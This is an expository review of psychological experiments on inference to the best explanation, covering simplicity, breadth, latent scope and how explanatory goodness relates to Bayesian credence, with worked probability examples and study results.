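# How people infer the best explanation: the psychological evidence

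## What inference to the best explanation is, and how psychologists study it

Inference to the best explanation is reasoning in which a person concludes that a hypothesis is true, or probably true, because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals would. In a standard example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a walker notices oddly shaped marks in the snow and concludes that a person on snowshoes recently passed by. A trained monkey might have worn the snowshoes, or an artist might have etched the marks by hand, but the walker believes neither because both are far worse explanations. Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, objects that such examples make the reasoning look easier than it often is. The monkey explanation is not a serious rival, whereas the losing hypotheses in the famous scientific cases had real strengths. The wave theory of light, for instance,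 had to displace a particle theory that carried Newton's authority.

An inference to the best explanation can reach a false conclusion even when all the evidence is true, whereas in deduction true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Induction is also uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) uses that term narrowly, for inferences based only on observed frequencies: most people who live in Chelsea are rich, John lives in Chelsea, so John is probably rich. Inference to the best explanation may also draw on frequencies, but it adds a judgment about how well a hypothesis would explain the facts. Suppose that Tim and Harry had a row that ended their friendship, and that someone then sees them jogging together. The best explanation seems to be that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle,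 that conclusion loses much of its support, even though all the earlier evidence is still true.

According to the psychologist Lombrozo's *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016), Gilbert Harman introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. It meant concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. Lipton then developed the idea into a detailed account of how people weigh evidence, in science and in ordinary life. "Abduction" is now a common synonym, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the word, used it for forming hypotheses that scientists would test later, and he never wrote of a best explanation.

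Harman's wording needs some revision. People can compare only the explanations that somebody has thought of, and the best of these may be merely "the best of a bad lot", as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put it. Scientists also sometimes accept none of the available hypotheses. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, therefore restricted the inference to available explanations that compete with one another, and added that the best of them must be good enough, though nobody has said exactly how good that is.

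### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

The "best" explanation can mean the one that is most probably true, which Lipton called the likeliest, or the one that would give the most understanding if it were true, which he called the loveliest. An explanation can be one without being the other. Saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", a power to cause sleep, is almost certainly correct but gives almost no understanding. A well-made conspiracy theory is unlikely to be true, but it would make sense of many puzzling facts if it were.

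Lipton argued that the theory should be about the loveliest explanation, the one that would provide the most understanding. A theory that people infer the likeliest explanation would come close to claiming only that people believe what they find most probable, and it would leave out how they judge what is probable. He compared this to explaining the success of great chefs by the tastiness of their meals. He made the bolder claim that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, so that an explanation seems probable to them partly because of the understanding it would provide.

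Defending this claim requires saying which features make an explanation lovely and showing that people tend to judge lovely explanations probable. But a critic could accept both points and still hold that people judge on other grounds that happen to accompany loveliness. For example, a precise hypothesis explains more than a vague one, but its predictions are also less likely to come true by luck, so by the ordinary rules of probability they support it more strongly when they succeed. Someone who favours the precise hypothesis may be responding to either fact. Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation*, conclude that evidence for a distinctly explanatory kind of inference has to show that explanatory considerations influence people's judgments. To show this, researchers need some account of what judgments the probabilities alone would justify.

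### Bayes's rule and a diagnosis

The usual account is Bayes's rule. It concerns credences, a person's degrees of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Before the evidence at hand comes in, each hypothesis has a prior probability. Each hypothesis also makes the evidence more or less probable. The rule sets the new credence in proportion to the product of these two numbers. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

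P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability. P(E | H), which statisticians call the likelihood, is the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(H | E) is the credence in H after learning E. The divisor P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is the same for every hypothesis, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = (P(H₁) × P(E | H₁)) / (P(H₂) × P(E | H₂))

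Explanation appears nowhere in either formula.

A medical case shows how Bayes's rule works. A patient has a fever and a rash. Disease A always causes both. Disease B always causes a fever but never a rash, disease C always causes a rash but never a fever, and nothing else causes either symptom. So the patient has A, or has B and C together. (Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, gave participants a problem with the same structure, using invented diseases on an alien planet.) Suppose A has a base rate, or frequency in the population, of 2%. B and C each have a base rate of 10% and occur independently, so having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. The probability of having both is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%. Both explanations make the symptoms certain, so their likelihoods are equal and only the priors matter. Bayes's rule therefore favours A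 by 2 to 1.

The same calculation is easier to follow with counts of people. Among 10,000 people, 200 have A and 100 have both B and C. If A is also independent of the others, about two people have all three diseases, which is few enough to ignore. So roughly two thirds of the people with a fever and a rash have A.

If the base rates of B and C rise to 20% each, the probability of having both is 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 400 people in 10,000. A still affects 200, so the two-disease explanation is now twice as probable as the one-disease explanation. The two explanations are equally probable when B and C each have a base rate of about 14%.

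The simpler explanation is often more probable in such comparisons because each extra independent cause multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If all three diseases had a base rate of 10%, A would be favoured by 10 to 1. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) describe how people might reason from the general fact that diseases are rare. Having one disease is usually more likely than having two, so an explanation with one disease should have the higher prior. But the advantage depends on the exact base rates, on whether the diseases are independent, and on how often they produce the symptoms. If A has a base rate of 2%, B and C each have a base rate of 10%, and half of the people with B also have C, then the pair has a probability of 5% and is favoured over A by 5 to 2. If B and C are independent but A produces both symptoms in only half of its cases, the likelihood of the symptoms under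 A falls to 0.5, and the two explanations are equally probable.

A different argument for simplicity applies to scientific theories and statistical models. A complicated model can fit chance features of the data used to build it, and it then predicts new data worse than a simpler model does. Several formal methods therefore give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability, as Lombrozo notes. Here too, enough data can make a more complex hypothesis more probable than a simpler one.

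A preference for simple explanations is therefore hard to interpret. If people choose A without knowing how common the diseases are, they may like simplicity for its own sake, or they may be assuming that the three diseases are about equally common, in which case A is also the more probable explanation by Bayes's rule. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to supply the base rates or find out what participants think they are.

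### How people reason and how they should

Any rule for changing one's beliefs can serve as a description of what people do or as a standard for what they ought to do. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, insist on keeping these apart, and the same division runs through the debate about inference to the best explanation. The descriptive question is whether people reason in this way. The normative question is whether they should. Explanationism, the view that explanatory goodness affects, or should affect, credence beyond what Bayes's rule allows, is an answer to one question or the other depending on which verb one picks. (Explanatory goodness is how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence if it were true.)

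Experiments can show that people's credences differ from those that Bayes's rule gives, but whether the difference is a mistake depends on whether Bayes's rule is the right standard, which philosophers dispute. Van Fraassen argued that a person who follows a rule that gives extra weight to good explanations can come to regard as fair a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a loss in one respect may be worth accepting for a gain in another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops the reply, such a rule might bring people to a high credence in the true hypothesis sooner than Bayes's rule does, and that could matter more than avoiding a guaranteed loss on hypothetical bets.

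The two approaches may be compatible. Bayes's rule is a way to update prior probabilities, but in its standard form it doesn't specify where people should get them. Lipton proposed elsewhere that people could use explanatory considerations to set their priors. A doctor with no figures for diseases A, B and C might reasonably start by giving the single disease a higher prior, and then apply Bayes's rule. Evidence that simplicity sways people's judgments would fit this combined view as well as it fits explanationism. Evidence that simplicity still swayed people who had the relevant probabilities and understood them would count against the combined view.

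### What psychologists measure

Philosophers use the term "explanatory virtue" for a feature that makes an explanation better. Lipton's candidates include how precise an explanation is, how much detail it gives about the underlying mechanism, and how far it unifies seemingly unrelated facts. Psychologists have concentrated on simplicity and breadth, the focus of Lombrozo's review of the field.

Simplicity and breadth are both hard to define. An explanation might be simple because it refers to few things or few kinds of thing, or because it can be stated briefly. Some philosophers doubt that simplicity belongs to hypotheses, since the same hypothesis can look simple in one wording and complex in another. Most of the experiments avoid the problem by counting causes and treating the explanation with fewer as simpler. Breadth, also called scope, is the number of observed facts that an explanation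 accounts for. In the diagnosis, A and the combination of B and C are equally broad, since each accounts for both symptoms, but A is simpler. B alone is as simple as A but narrower, because it leaves the rash unexplained. Experimenters can therefore vary one virtue while holding the other fixed.

The conclusions such an experiment can support depend on what participants have to do. In many studies, they read some facts and choose the explanation they prefer. This design helps show which features people value in an explanation and, if the experimenter also supplies base rates, how much probability they will give up to get those features. It is less informative about what people believe. Lombrozo asked participants for the "most satisfying" explanation and deliberately avoided "most likely", which might have told them what standard to apply. With that wording, participants could choose an explanation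 they found satisfying without thinking it true.

To learn whether explanatory goodness affects belief, researchers ask participants for their credences. Participants might watch an experimenter draw coloured balls from one of two urns and say, after each draw, how probable it is that the balls come from the first urn. Because researchers know what is in both urns, they can use Bayes's rule to calculate the exact probability and compare it with each answer. If participants also rate how well each hypothesis explains the draws, researchers can check whether those ratings help predict credences after accounting for the calculated probability. If they do, that would be evidence for explanationism as a description of human reasoning. It would not by itself show that the explanatory judgment came first, since people may rate an explanation highly because they already believe it.

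In other studies, people rate how well they understand something, such as how a familiar device works, and then write out an explanation. This design tests how closely people's feeling of understanding matches what they can explain. It produced the evidence for the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do. The ratings do not show which of two rival explanations someone would choose, or how confident they would be in it, but they bear on an assumption behind Lipton's theory. If people judge explanations by how much understanding they would provide, it matters whether people can tell how much they understand.

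## Choosing between explanations: simplicity and breadth

### One disease or two

Lombrozo ran four experiments in which students acted as doctors to aliens. In the first, an alien called Treda had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One invented disease always caused both symptoms, another always caused only the sore minttels, and a third always caused only the spots. The students weren't told how common the diseases were. Of the 24 who saw this version, 23 chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. When Lombrozo asked them why, 39% said that one disease was more probable than two, another 39% said that one was enough to account for the symptoms, and 17% appealed to simplicity.

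These students may have assumed that the three diseases were equally common. David Lagnado had tried to rule this out in a 1994 master's thesis by telling people the probability of having the single disease and the probability of having both of the others. According to Lombrozo, most of Lagnado's participants chose whichever explanation was more probable, and found the two equally good when their probabilities were equal, so simplicity seemed not to affect their judgments. But the participants were 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw every version of the problem, with only the probabilities changing. They could easily have guessed what the experiment was about.

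In the second experiment, Lombrozo therefore gave each of 144 students only one version. They read how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease, but not how many had two at once, so they had to multiply the base rates themselves. The single disease always affected 50 aliens. In the most extreme of the eight conditions, the other two affected 610 and 620, so about 504 aliens would have both if the diseases were independent. Having both was about ten times as probable as having the single disease, yet 7 of the 18 students in that condition (39%) chose the single disease. Across all the conditions, 71% of students chose it.

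To measure this preference, Lombrozo fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of a choice to the odds in the evidence:

ln(share choosing one disease / share choosing two) = a + b × ln(P(one disease) / P(two diseases))

If the share of students choosing each explanation matched its probability under Bayes's rule, a would be 0 and b would be 1. If b were below 1, the group would have given the base rates too little weight. If a were above 0, the group would have leaned towards the single disease before taking the base rates into account. Lombrozo estimated a at about 1.31 and b at about 0.80. Since e to the power 1.31 is about 3.7, the group behaved as if it favoured the single disease by about 3.7 to 1 in advance, a prior probability of 79%.

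The table compares this estimate with the choices. The second column gives the share who would choose one disease if choices matched the base rates alone, and the third gives the share with a 4-to-1 prior added.

| Odds of one disease against two | Base rates alone | With a 4-to-1 prior | Chose one disease, Experiment 2 | Chose one disease, Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% | 96% |
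| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% | 59% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% | not tested |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% | 41% |

A 4-to-1 prior in favour of one disease turns odds of 1:2 into 2:1, or 67%, which is exactly the share of students who chose one disease. At odds of 1:10, the same prior gives 29%, but 39% chose one disease, a difference of two students. The fitted line gives 37%, which is closer, because its slope is a little below 1. Lombrozo concluded that the group weighted the base rates appropriately, since the slope did not differ significantly from 1. But with only 18 students per condition, the estimate is imprecise, and the data are also compatible with a true slope of about 0.4.

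The 4-to-1 figure describes the group's choices, not any one student's credence. Each student chose once and never stated a probability. If every student had held a 4-to-1 prior and picked whichever explanation came out more probable, all of them would have chosen one disease at 1:2 and none would have at 1:10. The results could equally come from a mixture of students who ignored the base rates and students who followed them closely. Seventeen students also seemed to think, wrongly, that a disease that didn't cause a symptom would prevent it. Excluding them lowers the estimated prior slightly, to 76%.

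In the third experiment, 108 students learned the base rates by watching. For each disease, they saw 75 aliens flash past, some with a visible sign of the disease, such as a red dot on the forehead. They then chose an explanation and estimated how common each disease was. The preference for one disease was weaker than before, with an estimated prior of 68%, or about 2 to 1, in its favor. The frequency estimates were mostly accurate, but students who chose the single disease when two were more probable overestimated how common it was. It affected just under 7% of the aliens. When having two diseases was twice as probable as having one, these students put its frequency at 19% on average, against 8% among those who chose two. When having two was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29% and 10%, although that difference was not statistically reliable on its own.

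Students might have chosen the single disease because they overestimated its frequency, or choosing it might have distorted their memory of the frequencies. To test this, Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), used similar problems and varied whether people chose an explanation before or after estimating frequencies. Some people chose the simpler explanation when the evidence did not favour it. Those who chose before estimating misremembered the evidence as more favourable to that explanation. Choosing an explanation therefore seems to contribute to the distortion.

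In the fourth experiment, Lombrozo told students that 50 aliens had the single disease and 73 had both of the others. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of students who saw the same base rates but weren't told how many aliens had both diseases. Another group wasn't told this either but had to choose the "most likely" explanation, and 46% of them chose the single disease. The drop to 17% therefore seems to come more from the added information than from a hint to think about probability. This fits the view that people use simplicity to set their priors when they have no better basis for them. Some students may also have been unable to do the arithmetic. In the "most likely" group, those who chose the single disease were more often wrong on a separate problem about multiplying probabilities.

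### Which causes count

In these problems, the explanation with fewer causes also leaves fewer causes unexplained, but this isn't always the case. Suppose that Billy is tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. Depression may have caused both, or they may have arisen separately. The explanation that includes depression has three causes, and the other has only two. But the first leaves only the depression unexplained, while the second leaves both the insomnia and the poor appetite unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo call the number of unexplained causes "root simplicity", and they tested whether people care about this number or the total number of causes.

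In a problem with the same structure, using alien diseases, 83% of participants chose the explanation with three causes, only one of them unexplained. Other participants saw a simple chain, in which one disease could cause a second, which caused the symptoms. Including the first disease adds a cause but still leaves only one unexplained. In this problem, 44% chose the longer explanation, close to an even split. If people wanted as few causes as possible, they should have preferred the shorter explanation in both problems. The samples were small, with 36 people in total after almost half of the recruits failed checks that they understood the problem.

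People might also have reasoned that two diseases are unlikely to strike together by chance, so something probably caused both. Pacer and Lombrozo therefore ran a larger experiment, in which 291 people saw 120 aliens marked with the diseases each one had, so that they could see how often each combination occurred. In the chain problem, people's choices roughly matched these frequencies. In the other problem, they chose the explanation with one root more often than the frequencies warranted, as if they had given it a prior of 0.69, close to the 68% in Lombrozo's third experiment. Few participants mentioned simplicity when justifying their choices, so the preference may not correspond to what they would call simple.

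Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people like explanations with few root causes because they are efficient summaries that let someone who knows the root cause predict its effects and know where to intervene. Consistent with this, participants chose the one-root explanation more often when the root disease more reliably produced the other two, even though the frequencies always favoured the rival explanation by 2 to 1.

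### When people prefer more causes

An explanation with more causes usually has a lower prior probability, but it may make the evidence more probable. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people judge both by rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a sign of a high prior and complexity as a sign of a good fit to the evidence. To test this, they told participants that one disease "can cause" two symptoms in elves and that two other diseases can cause one each. When asked which kind of elf they would be more likely to meet at random, participants leaned towards an elf with the single disease, by 2.2 points on a scale that ran to 5 in each direction. When asked which elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, they leaned towards one with the other two diseases, by 1.4 points.

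Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, found the same pattern for priors but the opposite one for fit. Their participants thought a single disease more likely to produce both symptoms. In a follow-up they reproduced both results, and they attribute the conflict partly to what the wording implied about whether the symptoms occur independently. For example, suppose that every disease produces each of its symptoms in 80% of cases. Two diseases acting independently then produce both symptoms in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. A single disease also produces both in 64% of cases if its symptoms are independent, but in 80% if they always occur together, so both groups of participants may have been reasonable.

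If people value complexity mainly as a sign that an explanation fits the evidence, it should matter less when every explanation is certain to produce that evidence. Johnson and colleagues found that the preference for a single disease was strongest, at 3.8 points out of 5, when diseases always caused their symptoms. It fell to between 2.5 and 3 points when diseases caused them only some of the time, even though the stated figures made the symptoms about equally probable under both explanations. People favoured a single cause for both physical events, such as odd patterns in ultraviolet waves, and social ones, such as good teamwork in a volleyball team, but the preference was stronger for physical events.

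People can prefer complex explanations when they rate a finished explanation instead of diagnosing a cause. In one study, participants rated 24 answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where users answer one another's questions about topics such as history, law and public health. They gave higher ratings to answers with more root causes. In a follow-up, 90 people read explanations of facts such as the growth of China's population under the one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. Another was that people were living longer and that rich couples could afford the fines. Some participants read one of these, and others read both joined together. Across six such topics, 75 of the 90 gave higher average ratings to the joined explanations.

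A joined explanation can't be more probable than either of its parts, because it is true only if both parts are. But it makes the population growth less surprising. Readers who assume each stated cause is true have no reason to penalise extra ones, whereas Lombrozo's students had to decide which diseases the alien had. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, though they show that people don't always think an explanation with fewer causes is better.

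### Whether simplicity works through probability

If people prefer simple explanations only because they think them more probable, the preference should disappear once researchers control for the probabilities. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 233 adults the alien problem without base rates. Some rated how probable each explanation was, from 0 to 100, and the others rated how satisfying it was. All of them then estimated the priors and likelihoods that go into Bayes's rule. Simplicity affected both estimates. On average, participants gave the single disease a prior of 33%, against 23% for the pair, and a likelihood of 81%, against 66%. After the researchers controlled for these estimates, the single disease still scored about 28 points higher on both probability and satisfaction.

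In a second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo showed each of another 233 people the priors and likelihoods that one participant in the first study had given. The remaining advantage of the single disease fell to 13 points in ratings of probability. In ratings of satisfaction it was still 24 points, not reliably lower than before. They conclude that people use simplicity as a shortcut to probability, and use it more when the probability is hard to work out, but that people also find simple explanations satisfying for other reasons. For instance, such explanations may be easier to process or more pleasing.

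The 13 points are harder to interpret. They suggest that simplicity can sway people even when they have the relevant probabilities, which would count against the idea that it only helps them set their priors. But participants still had to combine those probabilities in their heads, using something like Bayes's rule, and they may have relied on simplicity because they couldn't do the calculation.

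Because the two scales differ, people's choice of the "most satisfying" explanation is also limited evidence of what they believe. In the second study, raising the stated prior by 10 points raised probability ratings by about 5 points and satisfaction ratings by about 2. People who call an explanation satisfying are therefore responding only partly to how probable it is, and may not think it true. Forcing a choice also hides how strong the preference is, since someone who leans slightly towards one disease gives the same answer as someone who is certain of it.

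### Breadth, and effects that nobody has checked

Psychologists have studied breadth less than simplicity. In a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, participants read about Cheryl, who felt nauseous, had gained weight and was tired. They preferred pregnancy, which explains all three symptoms, to a stomach virus, which explains only the nausea. This agrees with Bayes's rule unless the virus has a much higher prior, because if Cheryl had only a virus, her weight gain and tiredness would be coincidences. Participants also preferred pregnancy to three separate causes, one for each symptom. As Lombrozo points out, this choice is little evidence of a preference for simplicity, because participants' own estimates made the three causes together less probable than pregnancy.

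All of Cheryl's symptoms were known, but an explanation often predicts effects that nobody has checked for. The number of these effects is its latent scope. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, discusses an example from an earlier study. Half the members of an Amazonian tribe are hunters and half are spear fishermen. All of them carry spears, but only the fishermen carry nets. You meet a man with a spear and don't know whether he has a net. Is he more likely to be a hunter or a fisherman?

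Neither is more likely. In a tribe of 100 people, 50 hunters and 50 fishermen carry spears, so seeing a spear rules nobody out. In Bayes's rule, the priors are equal, and so are the likelihoods:

P(hunter | spear) / P(fisherman | spear) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1) = 1

Finding out about the net would settle the question, but without that information the two explanations are equally likely. Most people still choose the hunter, the explanation with the narrower latent scope.

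Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, found this preference for narrower explanations with magic spells. One spell caused lumps and spots, and another caused lumps, spots and bumps. Participants knew that a victim had lumps, but not whether the victim had spots or bumps. When they wrote their own most satisfying explanation, 72% of the answers named the narrower spell, 7% named the broader one and 21% named neither. When participants were told that the two spells were equally common and had to choose the more likely one, they chose the narrower spell 80% of the time. The preference also appeared in a medical version, in which some laboratory results were still pending. In that version the researchers varied which disease was more common, with no reliable effect on the ratings.

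One proposal is that people penalise an explanation for each prediction that remains unconfirmed. Samuel Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people guess whether missing evidence is present from how common it is in general. For example, people judging whether a man is a hunter would reason that few people carry nets, so he probably has none, so he is probably a hunter. This is a mistake because they should consider only the people he could be, half of whom carry nets.

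Stephan argues that many participants are making sensible guesses about the story. If you are close enough to see a spear, you would probably notice a net, so not seeing one suggests there isn't one. Participants might also take a "satisfying" diagnosis to mean one that is better for the patient, with fewer symptoms. And when they must choose between hunter and fisherman, they can't give the correct answer, that the two are equally likely.

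Stephan tested these objections in six experiments with 2,200 participants. In the first, 80% chose the hunter when given the original story. The share rose to 93% in a version where the unseen feature was a gold molar, although it should have dropped because a molar is easy to miss. But when Stephan asked participants what they would have answered in their own words, about a third clearly said that both options were equally likely. In the next experiment, whose scale included this answer, the preference remained in the net version and disappeared in the molar version. Stephan concludes that only a minority of people make a real error.

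Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues replied in 2024 in *The latent scope bias*. They listed 35 earlier studies and Stephan's seven (the six experiments and a supplementary one), and added two of their own in which participants could write whatever they liked. When participants were asked for the most satisfying explanation, 55% of the answers named the narrow explanation and only 8% the broad one. When they were asked for the most likely explanation, the figures were 62% and 6%. The remaining answers were noncommittal. They report that the overwhelming majority of the 44 studies showed a preference for narrow latent scope, and call the effect "both replicable and robust".

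The new studies show that the preference doesn't depend on forced choice or on the word "satisfying". They do less to answer the objection about sensible guesses, because participants weren't told why some symptoms were unknown. In Stephan's supplementary study, the preference was significant when participants were given no reason, but not when they learned that someone had spilled coffee on the laboratory results. But other experiments that gave a reason for the missing evidence did find the preference. Stephan's last experiment, which addressed all of these objections at once, also found it, but only when the unseen feature was rare.

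The tally of 44 studies also doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and several of the studies found the preference only under certain conditions. The evidence supports a real tendency whose strength depends on the question and on how people can answer it. The tendency may also affect later reasoning. In a 2020 study listed by Khemlani and colleagues, people who chose the narrow explanation as more satisfying then made predictions as if it were certainly true.

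## Whether a good explanation raises belief

Other experiments bear more directly on belief, because they ask people for probabilities or verdicts instead of preferences.

### Causes, stories and verdicts

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second probability can't be higher than the first, yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. Students made the same error, called the conjunction fallacy. They gave a probability of 2.2% for a flood drowning more than 1,000 people anywhere in North America,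 but 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

The invasion gave the forecasters a reason why relations might break down, which seems to have made the breakdown more believable. However, each forecaster saw only one version, and those whose version left out the invasion may not have thought of a crisis over Poland. People who learn of a plausible cause can reasonably raise their estimate of its effect, even if they don't find the resulting story a better explanation of anything.

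Explaining a hypothesis can also raise confidence in it without any new information. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe an experiment in which people who explained a hypothetical result of a football game then thought that result more likely than did people who explained the opposite one. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed many such experiments and proposed a reason. To explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and look for information, in ways that favor the hypothesis over the alternatives.

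If Koehler is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they explain anything. Carroll (1978) had already found such an effect in *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event*. Before the 1976 presidential election, students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than students who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Carroll proposed that imagining an event makes it easier to imagine again, and that people take this ease as a sign of probability. On either account, the quality of the explanation may not matter much. Koehler also argued that considering an alternative "breaks the inertia" of thinking about one outcome. Hirt (2003) cites an experiment that supported this, in which people explained a football team's win and then a different result.

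Explaining can also change what people learn. Joseph Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder published two experiments in 2013 in which participants learned to sort items into categories. Those who explained why items belonged to their categories looked for broad patterns, which hindered their learning when the patterns had exceptions. Someone who overlooks the exceptions will also see less reason to doubt the pattern.

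The best-known evidence on stories comes from experiments that the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie ran with mock jurors in the 1980s. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) says they used 119 statements from a real trial in which a man called Johnson had killed a man called Caldwell. Some statements supported the prosecution's story of murder, and others the defence's story of self-defence. Pennington and Hastie presented each side's evidence either in the order the events had happened ("story order") or in the order the witnesses had testified. When only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, 78% of the jurors chose a murder verdict. When only the defence's evidence was in story order, 31% did. The figure was about 60% when both sides' evidence was in the same kind of order.

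All of these jurors received the same evidence, and under Bayes's rule the order in which they heard it should not affect their final credence. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) propose that people facing a complex decision summarise the evidence in a causal model and base their decision on it. Story order makes the model easier to build, but it may also make the evidence easier to remember, which could affect the verdict even if jurors never judged how good the explanation was. Their verdicts depended on both their credence and how much certainty they thought a conviction required.

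### Ratings and credences in an urn experiment

A simpler task lets researchers calculate the correct credence exactly. In an experiment published in 2011, the philosopher Jonah Schupbach had 26 people interviewed individually. Each saw two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter chose an urn by tossing a fair coin, didn't tell participants which it was, and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the draws so far, on a scale from "extremely poor explanation" to "extremely good explanation". They then said how likely it was that the balls came from urn A. They could see a picture of the urns' contents throughout.

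Schupbach wanted to know which formula for explanatory goodness best matched the ratings. One candidate, from the statistician I. J. Good, compares how probable the evidence is under a hypothesis with how probable it is overall:

goodness of H = ln(P(E | H) / P(E))

The probability that the first ball is black is 0.75 under urn A, 0.375 under urn B and 0.5625 overall. If it is black, urn A therefore scores about 0.29 and urn B about −0.41. Several formulas of this kind predicted the ratings well.

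Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *The role of explanatory considerations in updating*, used the same data to test whether the ratings helped predict credences. The correct Bayesian probability alone accounted for 83% of the variation in stated credences, and adding the two goodness ratings raised this to 90%. Extra predictors always improve the fit somewhat, so Douven and Schupbach also compared the models using AIC, a measure that penalises each added predictor. An AIC gap of more than 10 counts as strong evidence against the worse model, and the model without the ratings was worse by over 120.

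This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use explanation only to set their prior probabilities. The coin toss fixed the priors at 0.5 and the contents of the urns fixed the likelihoods, so participants did not need explanatory judgments to estimate either. If they were following Bayes's rule, their ratings should not have improved the predictions.

### A rule that rewards the best explanation

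Explanationists have proposed rules that could produce such a pattern. In the version that the philosopher Igor Douven has studied most, each hypothesis starts with its prior times its likelihood, as in Bayes's rule. The hypothesis that best explains the evidence then receives a bonus, and a final division makes the credences add up to 1:

new P(Hᵢ) = (P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) + bonus(Hᵢ)) / sum over all j of (P(Hⱼ) × P(E | Hⱼ) + bonus(Hⱼ))

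The bonus is a fixed positive number for the best explanation and 0 for the others. If the bonus is 0 for every explanation, the formula is Bayes's rule.

Suppose the first ball is black. Urn A's prior times its likelihood is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and urn B's is 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875. Bayes's rule gives urn A a credence of 0.375 / 0.5625, or about 0.67. Urn A is also the better explanation, since it makes a black ball more probable. Adding an illustrative bonus of 0.1 to urn A's product raises its credence to 0.475 / 0.6625, or about 0.72. If the second ball is also black, urn A's credence rises to 0.81 under Bayes's rule and 0.86 under the bonus rule.

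The regression shows that explanatory ratings help predict credences, but not that people follow the bonus rule. If they did, they would favour the better explanation more strongly than Bayes's rule does. People in early urn experiments tended to do the opposite. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards reported in 1966 that people usually change their credences too little, which they called conservatism. Someone could give weight to explanatory goodness and still be less confident in urn A than they should be under Bayes's rule.

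### Do the ratings influence belief or reflect it?

The sample was small, with 26 people giving 260 answers, and answers from the same person tend to resemble one another, so the answers are not independent. Douven and Schupbach addressed this lack of independence with models that allowed for differences between participants. Douven (2020), in *Can the Evidence for Explanatory Reasoning Be Explained Away?*, reports that adding the two ratings still improved AIC by about 76. Douven also tested whether random errors in people's probability estimates could account for the result, but adjusting the Bayesian probabilities for such errors made the predictions worse at every error rate tried. The repeated answers and this kind of random error therefore don't seem to explain the finding, though it still comes from a few people doing one unusual task.

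In another analysis, *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* replaced the participants' ratings with goodness scores calculated from formulas such as Good's. These scores also improved the predictions, but less than the ratings did. This is weaker evidence for explanationism than it may appear, because when the two urns start out equally likely, Good's score for all the draws so far is just the logarithm of twice the Bayesian probability, so it adds no information. The score may improve the predictions only because people's credences don't rise in a straight line with the correct probabilities.

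The participants' own ratings predicted their credences better than the formulas did, so the ratings probably contain something not captured by the formulas. But that could be the credences themselves, if people rated an urn as a good explanation because they already believed it was the one in use. The experimenter asked for the ratings first, but this doesn't rule out that possibility, because participants may have formed a view about the urn before answering anything.

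Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015), in *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, found evidence that prior beliefs can affect ratings of explanations. They gave 237 people reports of invented studies. Some hypotheses were credible, such as that coffee causes high blood pressure, and others were not, such as that eating pizza causes immunity to flu. Participants rated how well each hypothesis explained the results on a scale from 1 to 7. The credible hypotheses averaged 5.08 and the others 3.95. The strength of the statistical evidence had no reliable effect on the ratings.

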